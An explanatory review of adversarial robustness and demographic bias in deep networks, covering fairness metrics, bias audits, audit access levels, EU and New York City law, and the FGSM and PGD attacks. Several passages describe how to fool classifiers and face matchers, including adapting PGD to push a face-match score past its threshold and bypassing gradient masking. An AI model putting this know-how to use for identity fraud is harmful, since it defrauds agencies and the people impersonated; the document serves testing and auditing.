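# Adversarial Robustness and Demographic Bias in Deep Neural Networks, and What Interpretability Adds to Their Diagnosis

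## The two failures and what it means to look inside a network

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Developers choose the design and the data, and training sets the internal numbers that determine what the program does. These networks sort photographs, match faces, read X-rays and rank job applications, often with high average accuracy, but they can still fail in two ways. Someone can deliberately make a small change to an input so that the network gets it wrong, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. A network can also make more mistakes on one demographic group than on another, which is one form of demographic bias. A tester can measure both failures by feeding in inputs and recording outputs. Explaining them may require examining the computation in between, which is the subject of interpretability research.

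### How a small image classifier works

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1. The input feeds into two successive layers of 100 units each, followed by an output layer of ten units, one for each digit.

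A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel value by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. The second layer does the same with the first layer's 100 activations, and the output layer turns the second layer's activations into ten scores. The softmax formula then rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities. The network's answer is the digit with the largest of these numbers. Counting the weights and one constant per unit, the network has 89,610 adjustable numbers.

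Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the average loss stops falling. After training, the digit network made no errors on its training images and misclassified 1.64% of the test images, which were not used in training.

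Many deployed systems instead answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether two photographs show the same person. The network produces a single score $r(x)$ for the input $x$. The system reports a positive when $r(x) > t$, where $t$ is the decision threshold. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Classification*, show that the best threshold is 1/2 if the score is the true probability of a positive and false alarms and misses are equally bad. If false alarms are worse, the threshold should be higher.

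Suppose 1,000 pairs of photographs include 100 true matches, and the system reports 90 of those as matches, along with 18 pairs that do not match. Its false negative rate is 10/100, or 10%. Its false positive rate is 18/900, or 2%. Its accuracy is 97.2%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a system that never reported a match would reach 90%.

### Small changes that cause errors

Szegedy and colleagues were also the first to report adversarial examples in deep networks, and they coined the term. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network output $l$:

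$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^{784}$$

Here $f$ is the network's answer, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. For the digit network, a root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel, about 15 steps on the usual 256-level grey scale, reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is a larger disturbance, but it caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

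The altered images also caused some errors in networks they were not designed for. Images made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors in the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while images made for the 100-unit network caused errors in the 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues also found close adversarial examples for every image they tried on much larger networks, so the small size of the digit network does not explain the result.

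Later work usually fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much damage it can do. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as small but "intentionally worst-case". In their MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set this beside ordinary training. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it:

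$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The correct label is $y$, the change is $\delta$, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. (The algorithms that search for $\delta$ differ a good deal in strength.)

A budget needs a measure of size. The L-infinity measure is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. The single-pixel change is therefore larger under L-infinity but smaller under L2, and a network that resists attacks limited by one measure may not resist attacks limited by the other. Both measures only approximate whether two images show the same picture. Rotating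 a photograph by a few degrees preserves its content but can change many pixel values substantially.

To explain why such small changes matter, Mądry and colleagues work through a simple model, a weighted sum of the pixels. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ and moves every pixel the full amount in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 weights of size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the score rises by 3.92. If the signs of the changes were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.14. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like such sums for this to be the main cause of their vulnerability. The arithmetic at least explains why random noise has little effect.

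### Unequal errors and unequal decisions

An error gap is the difference or the ratio between two demographic groups' error rates, and the choice of measure can change which system appears more biased. Suppose face matcher X wrongly rejects 1% of one group and 3% of another, while matcher Y wrongly rejects 10% and 15%. Y has the larger difference (5 percentage points against 2), but X has the larger ratio (3 against 1.5). *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) compares differences, ratios and a measure based on sample size, and shows that they can rank the same algorithms differently.

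Uneven data can produce an unintended gap between groups. A hypothetical clinic trains a classifier to detect a rash from photographs, using only skin redness on a scale from 0 to 10. Of its 1,000 training photographs, 900 show light skin and 100 show dark skin, and half of each group has the rash. On light skin, healthy patches spread evenly from 0 to 5 and rashes from 5 to 10. On dark skin, where the same rash looks less red, healthy patches range from 0 to 3 and rashes from 3 to 7.

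The classifier applies the same threshold to every patient. At 5, it misses 25 of the 50 rashes on dark skin and makes no other mistakes. At 3, it catches every rash but wrongly flags 180 of the 450 healthy light-skinned patients. Training that minimises total errors therefore sets the threshold at 5. The clinic can then report 97.5% accuracy, even though the false negative rate is zero for light skin and 50% for dark skin.

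Equal numbers of photographs from each group would not fix this classifier. With 500 from each, a threshold of 3 gives fewer errors than a threshold of 5 (100 against 125), but the errors are now false alarms for light-skinned patients. Redness is the wrong thing to measure, or at least is not enough on its own.

A gap in errors also differs from a gap in how often each group receives a favourable decision. Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 20 of 100 in group B. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, so it would make no errors in either group but approve 50% of A and 20% of B. If a rule required the lender to approve 35 from each group, it would have to reject at least 15 applicants in A who would repay and accept at least 15 in B who would default.

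The conflict is general. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay, and suppose the lender's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups. Each group's approval rate is then $p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. When $p$ differs between the groups, the approval rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR. In that case, the lender approves applicants who would repay and applicants who wouldn't at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the corresponding result for scores.

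They also recount the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, which involved another criterion. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both claims could be true, because only a perfect score can satisfy both criteria when the groups reoffend at different rates. Anyone who calls a system "unbiased" therefore has to specify which quantity they compared.

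An auditor can calculate approval rates from the decisions alone, but error rates also require the true outcomes, and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Shortcuts as a possible common cause

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, offer one possible explanation for both failures. The network may have learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

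Real cases follow the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. It did badly on scans from new hospitals.

A network can learn a shortcut even when its training data contain the intended pattern. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on a toy task. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, but the training data also contain a simpler pattern that correlates with the label. In the analysis, this simpler pattern competes with the intended one during training and eventually suppresses it.

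Geirhos and colleagues connect both failures to shortcuts. They attribute adversarial examples "at least partly" to shortcut learning because adversarial changes disturb patterns that are highly predictive in the data but nearly invisible to people. Demographic bias can arise because a rule that fits the majority can score well while failing an under-represented group. The clinic's redness threshold is close to such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, since the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. Barocas and colleagues explain that deleting a sensitive attribute often fails because many other details, each only slightly correlated with group membership, can together predict it accurately.

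The common cause is a hypothesis, and it does not explain every case. Blurred photographs or wrong labels in one group could produce an error gap without any shortcut, and the weighted-sum arithmetic produces adversarial examples without one. But average accuracy does hide both failures. Ordinary test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidences. Training lowers the average loss over such images. As Mądry and colleagues point out, that objective does not account for an attacker. It also gives a small group no more weight than its numbers. The digit network had a test error of 1.64% but no resistance to attack, and the clinic's classifier had an accuracy of 97.5% but missed half the rashes on dark skin.

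### What interpretability means

A network that classifies stars by shape and one that classifies them by location can give identical answers on an ordinary test set. A tester who suspects that a network uses location can check by moving the stars, but one who hasn't thought of location needs another way to discover what the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs.

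Input attribution explains one prediction at a time by assigning a score to each part of the input. For an image, these scores form an attribution map. A map that highlights the grass around a cow would be a useful warning, but it would not show how the network represents grass or what later layers do with that information. The maps can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters.

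Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's features and the computations that combine them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the field's informal working assumptions: activations encode features, successive layers combine them in structured "circuits", and people can understand the result, at least in part. The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description.

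Single units are a poor place to look for features. In the 2013 paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues found that the digit images that most strongly activated one unit shared a visible property, such as a particular stroke. But images that scored highest on a random mixture of units shared properties just as clearly. Researchers now often look for features as directions in the whole space of activations. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, makes these directions harder to find. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data and finds that shortcuts, too, are spread through the whole network, with early layers mostly encoding the false cue and deep layers mostly losing the intended one.

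Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. A simple classifier may be able to read the hospital's identity from the activations of a pneumonia detector even if the detector makes no use of it. To test for use, a researcher has to change the part of the activations that encodes the hospital and check whether the pneumonia score changes. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for analyses that include such interventions. These analyses can still miss other pathways that contribute to the same behaviour, and confirming a mechanism by experiment does not guarantee a reliable repair. Interventions also require the ability to read and alter activations, which testers of a deployed system often lack.

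## Deciding what to test and what access the test needs

How people use a network determines what a test must establish, and therefore whether the tester needs to see the network's activations. Suppose an agency that pays unemployment benefits verifies identity with a face matcher, which compares each claimant's selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. If the match score is above the threshold, the agency pays. Otherwise the claim goes to a manual review that takes three weeks.

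### The decision and the people it can harm

A false negative in this system delays payment to a genuine claimant. A false positive pays an impostor and may leave the real licence holder unable to claim. Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them from impostors. With a false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 1%, 1,980 genuine claimants have to wait and 10 impostors get paid. A higher threshold might change the rates to 5% and 0.1%. Then 4,950 genuine claimants would wait and one impostor would get paid, so the agency would stop nine more impostors but delay 2,970 more genuine claimants.

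The agency has to decide whether that exchange is worthwhile, since no test can settle it. The tester needs to know the decision because groups may differ at one threshold and not at another. The decision also doesn't carry over to other uses. If police use the same matcher to search for a suspect, a false positive can lead officers to an innocent person.

The tester should also check what happens after the network produces its output. If reviewers cleared most rejected claimants within an hour, a gap between groups in the matcher's false negative rate would do little harm. If review took three weeks, the same gap could leave one group short of rent money more often than another.

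### Which groups to compare, and how to record membership

Comparing men with women, and then one ethnic group with another, can miss a gap that affects a combination of the two. Suppose a hiring tool considers 100 men and 100 women from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. It selects 60 men and 40 women from A, and 40 men and 60 women from B. The selection rate is 50% for men, for women, and for each ethnic group. But it is 40% for women in A and men in B, and 60% for men in A and women in B.

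Testing intersections of demographic groups takes more data. If a tester has 50 genuine pairs of photographs for an intersection and sees no false rejections, they can rule out only a false rejection rate above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Testers therefore need to list the groups before collecting data.

People's demographic groups can be identified from their own answers, official records or an annotator's judgement of a photograph, and these sources can disagree. The best choice depends on the suspected fault. A tester who thinks the camera underexposes dark skin should measure skin tone, while one checking for unlawful discrimination needs the categories that the law protects.

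Demographic information is often missing. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The audits report an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

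To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. If $a_{\text{app}}$ members of a group applied, $a_{\text{sel}}$ of them were successful, and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate $SR_a$ satisfies

$$\frac{a_{\text{sel}}}{a_{\text{app}}+x} \;\le\; SR_a \;\le\; \frac{a_{\text{sel}}+x}{a_{\text{app}}+x}$$

The lower bound assumes that all the applicants whose group is unrecorded belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper bound assumes that they all belong to it and were selected. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 20 applicants did not state their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, and the ratio from 0.67 to 1.

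In audits that disclosed the number of unrecorded applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that unrecorded applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as recorded ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### What an attacker can change and know

To test adversarial robustness, the tester has to choose a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a standard vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some attackers want to make a system unavailable or extract private information from it. Others want it to produce a wrong output of their choosing, which Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity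 violation. They can attempt this with adversarial examples or by "poisoning" the system, which means corrupting it during training.

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs to the finished system, and may be able to query it and see the answers. The remaining entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which attackers can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

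How much control a benefit claimant has over the input depends on the agency's app. If the app accepts an uploaded file, the claimant can alter every pixel, and a perturbation budget on pixel values describes the attack reasonably well. If the app requires a live photograph, the claimant can change only what is in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or identify them as someone else. A small limit on every pixel describes this attack poorly because the change is large inside the frames and zero elsewhere.

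Real attackers often use simpler methods. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, one man wore wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

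The NIST taxonomy also describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. This is a good reason to include simple image edits in a test. It is weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, because an attack that produced a confident wrong answer would not have been among the uncertain samples.

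The attacker's knowledge matters too. In the taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send it queries. A grey-box attacker is in between and might know the architecture but not the weights.

Keeping the model secret offers limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the agency allows five attempts per claim, a fraud ring would need 200 claims to send 1,000 queries. The ring could also design the attack on its own substitute network and use the agency's system only for the final attempt. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend white-box attacks mainly for testing the worst case, even though few attackers know the model that well.

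### Levels of access

Testers describe their own access in the same terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two categories to the usual three. With "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any computation on the network but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access means access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system. For robustness and demographic bias, the levels permit roughly the following.

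| Access | What the tester obtains | Tests and diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Error rates by group, if the tester has group labels and true answers; matched-pair tests, which change only the signs of a demographic attribute; attacks by hand, by repeated queries or by transfer from another network |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or activations | Attacks that use the probabilities; with activations, linear probes (simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from them) |
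| De facto white-box | Any computation on the network, through a controlled interface | Attacks that use gradients; attacks on the activations themselves; attribution maps from gradients; analysis of features; interventions on activations; further training |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, without restriction | The same, on the tester's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Checks for wrong labels and missing groups; review of the developer's choices and earlier repairs |

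Definitions of black-box and grey-box access vary. The NIST taxonomy counts attacks that use a model's confidence scores as black-box, whereas Casper and colleagues class access to output probabilities as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the tester received. A tester who sees only "match" or "no match" can measure error rates at the current threshold, but needs the scores to calculate them for every threshold.

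### The case for internal access, and the replies

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only query a network cannot assess it rigorously. A query can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that a network has none. Failures are also harder to find with queries alone, because the tester cannot use gradients to calculate which way to change each pixel and has to estimate this from many queries or reuse an attack developed on another network. If few attacks succeed, the network may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

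Testing by queries also depends on who chooses the queries. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. When a test finds a fault, the outputs are little help in repairing it, beyond supplying failed cases to add to the training data.

Casper and colleagues' argument for interpretability is more speculative. They imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence than sample conversations that the chatbot does not do this. The same reasoning would apply to a hiring model and an applicant's ethnicity. In practice, though, an auditor can try only some classifiers, and the activations may hold the information in a form that those classifiers cannot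 detect. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large networks is an open challenge.

Their case is strongest for adversarial robustness, where access to gradients can change the measured result. Measuring an error gap requires group labels and true outcomes but not the model's weights, and the New York audits suggest that bias auditors often lack even the group labels.

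*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as a minimum. It points out that black-box results come from the system's actual behaviour, that the same method works whatever the system's internals, and that it carries less risk than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about what level of access should be the default.

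Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. A leaked face matcher would also let fraudsters mount white-box attacks. Casper and colleagues propose structured access as a compromise, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and auditors run their computations there through an interface. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, then submit them to run on the real model and data. Alternatively, they could work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, both common in financial auditing, would add legal protection.

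On-site work is expensive, and preparing a model for further training can take weeks or months of experiments unless the developer shares its code and settings. The interface also has to withhold more than the weights themselves, because other values, such as the products of weights and activations, may allow someone to reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues call designing a flexible and secure interface an open research problem. They also note that developers have a strong incentive to refuse access, since an audit may expose faults that damage their reputation or make them legally liable.

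### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Article 10, on data governance, sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data, and requires providers to look for and correct biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary.

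Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples "where appropriate", but it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes such attacks from natural changes in the data. A provider needs separate tests for each, because a face matcher that copes with a new camera may still fail when someone wears printed adversarial glasses.

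These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under EU product safety law. Annex III includes employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For systems already on the market by those dates, the duties generally apply only if the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

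The same amendment addresses missing group labels. Its new Article 4a allows providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

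The Act requires internal access in some cases, as a last resort. Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an independent organisation that checks whether they comply with the Act. If other reasonable checks have proved insufficient, Annex VII entitles this body, on a reasoned request, to access the trained model, including its relevant parameters.

*Article 74* of the EU AI Act gives national authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and data sets, where relevant to their tasks, which is outside-the-box access. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and testing based on the data and documents has proved insufficient. The article does not mention weights or activations. This omission could matter because the code that defines and trains a network does not contain what the network learned.

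The 2026 amendment goes further than Article 74 for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can order companies to provide access to these systems and explain them, and it can appoint outside experts to help.

New York City's law requires much less. CIO Dive reported that enforcement would begin on 5 July 2023. Since then, employers who use a covered hiring tool have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum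 impact ratio and does not require anyone to test the tool's robustness or examine its internal computation.

Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can miss a large gap in selection rates. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups receive scores, and 50 from each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.25.

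Compliance has been poor. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% use applicant tracking software. Not all of that software falls under the law, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs does, so the difference does not measure violations. In the published audits, auditors may pool data from several employers, so readers cannot tell how the tool performs at any one of them. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and often did so for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

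The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's own agency had found one. The agency had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a Comptroller's statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

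### A specification for the identity check

The benefits agency could write its choices down as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| System | The exact version of the matcher, with the agency's app, threshold and manual review |
| Harms | False negative: a three-week delay for a genuine claimant. False positive: payment to an impostor |
| Groups | Sex, four ethnic groups and their eight intersections; three age bands |
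| Membership | Claimants' own answers on a voluntary form, stored apart from their claims; the audit reports how many did not answer and the resulting bounds |
| Genuine pairs | 1,500 for each intersection, or 12,000 in total, from the phones that claimants use |
| Impostor pairs | Two people of the same sex, ethnic group and age band |
| Expected attacker | Wants to pass as a particular person; can change their appearance or show a picture to the camera; has five attempts per claim; does not know the weights |
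| Worst-case attacker | Has the same goal and physical limits, but knows the weights |
| Access | Match scores for every pair; gradients through an interface on the vendor's servers; a description of the training data |
| Limits | False negative rate of at most 3% in every intersection; at most 1% of the expected attacker's claims succeed |

The impostor pairs match on sex, ethnicity and age because a sensible fraudster would choose the identity of someone similar. Random pairs would include many easy cases and make the matcher look safer than it is. The limits determine the sample size. If an intersection has a false negative rate of 2%, 1,500 pairs will produce about 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval will run from about 1.4% to 2.8%, just narrow enough to show the rate is below 3%.

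The agency should set the limits before anyone sees a result. Gerchick and colleagues describe a risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or models that give the most favourable figures. The agency should also write the access the test needs into its purchase contract, because the vendor would have much less reason to agree after a bad result. That access should include activations, in case the test finds a gap that the training data cannot explain.

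## Measuring robustness to adversarial inputs

Testers usually report adversarial robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the attacks used in the test. An input counts as safe if those attacks failed on it, even though a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the share of inputs that the network would classify correctly under every change within the perturbation budget. The gap between the two depends on the attacks used.

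### A one-step attack

The simplest attack follows from the weighted sum of pixels described earlier. For a score $w^\top x$, the most damaging change $\eta$ within the budget, and the resulting rise in the score, are

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.02 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2.0. If the signs of the input changes are random, each input adds or subtracts 0.0002, and the score typically changes by about 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The aligned change therefore has about 100 times the effect, a ratio that grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

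Whether a shift of 2.0 matters depends on the scores the model normally produces. It would turn a score of −1 into +1, which in a two-class model with the usual sigmoid output raises the probability of the second class from 27% to 73%. The same shift would barely change the probabilities of a model whose scores are usually around 50. A classifier's ordinary scores can also grow with the number of pixels, so larger images don't necessarily make it more fragile.

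A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves like one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to define the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. The method is exact for a two-class linear model. It raised the error rate of one such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99% with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

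The success of FGSM has been the main argument for the linear account of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the account more directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would usually fall in the same region. They don't, and the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear account, but it refutes only the literal version. FGSM only needs the loss to increase overall along the path, which can happen even if the function bends many times. The bends are still a good reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

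### An attack in many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues introduced it as a test and a training method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Under an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
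3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range back to the nearest valid one. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the network still answers correctly, start again from another random point.

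In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Suppose PGD is applied to a pixel with a value of 100 on the 256-level scale, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the random start moves the pixel to 103 and the gradient is then positive three times in a row, the pixel goes to 105, 107 and 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have moved, the pixel goes back to 106. FGSM would have moved it straight to 108 and stopped. If the network makes an error only when this pixel is between 3 and 5 levels brighter than it was originally, PGD can find the error but FGSM misses it.

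The same loop works on systems other than ordinary classifiers. To attack the benefits agency's face matcher, a tester would replace the loss with the match score $r(x)$ and increase that score step by step until it passes the threshold $t$. The loop takes much more computing time than FGSM. With a hundred steps and five restarts on 10,000 images, it requires five million gradient computations, compared with 10,000 for FGSM.

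Mądry, Makelov and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as any gradient-based attack can be. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), their evidence was that many runs from different random starts ended at similar peaks of the loss. This is suggestive, but every run could miss the same narrow peak. The argument also assumes that the gradient is a useful guide to finding adversarial inputs, which is not true for many proposed defences.

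### How a weak attack makes a network look safe

Even without a deliberate defence, the choice of attack changes the result. In *RobustBench*, the documentation of a public benchmark, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack one robust network on 50 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Before any attack, the network classifies 46 of them correctly. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 correct. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size leaves 27, and a further version with a different loss causes one more error, leaving 26. The measured robust accuracy therefore falls from 58% to 52%.

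Attacks also fail on different images, so testers combine them by counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 35, including 15 on which the first failed. Separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 60% and 65%. But both attacks failed on only 45 images, so the right figure is 45%.

Larger errors come from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. PGD then never moves from its random start, and measured robust accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy. But raising a pixel from 47 to 49 changes its rounded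 value from 32 to 64, so the defence can turn a change of 2 levels into one of 32. An attacker can get around the zero gradient by computing gradients as if the rounding step were absent, while still testing each candidate image on the real network.

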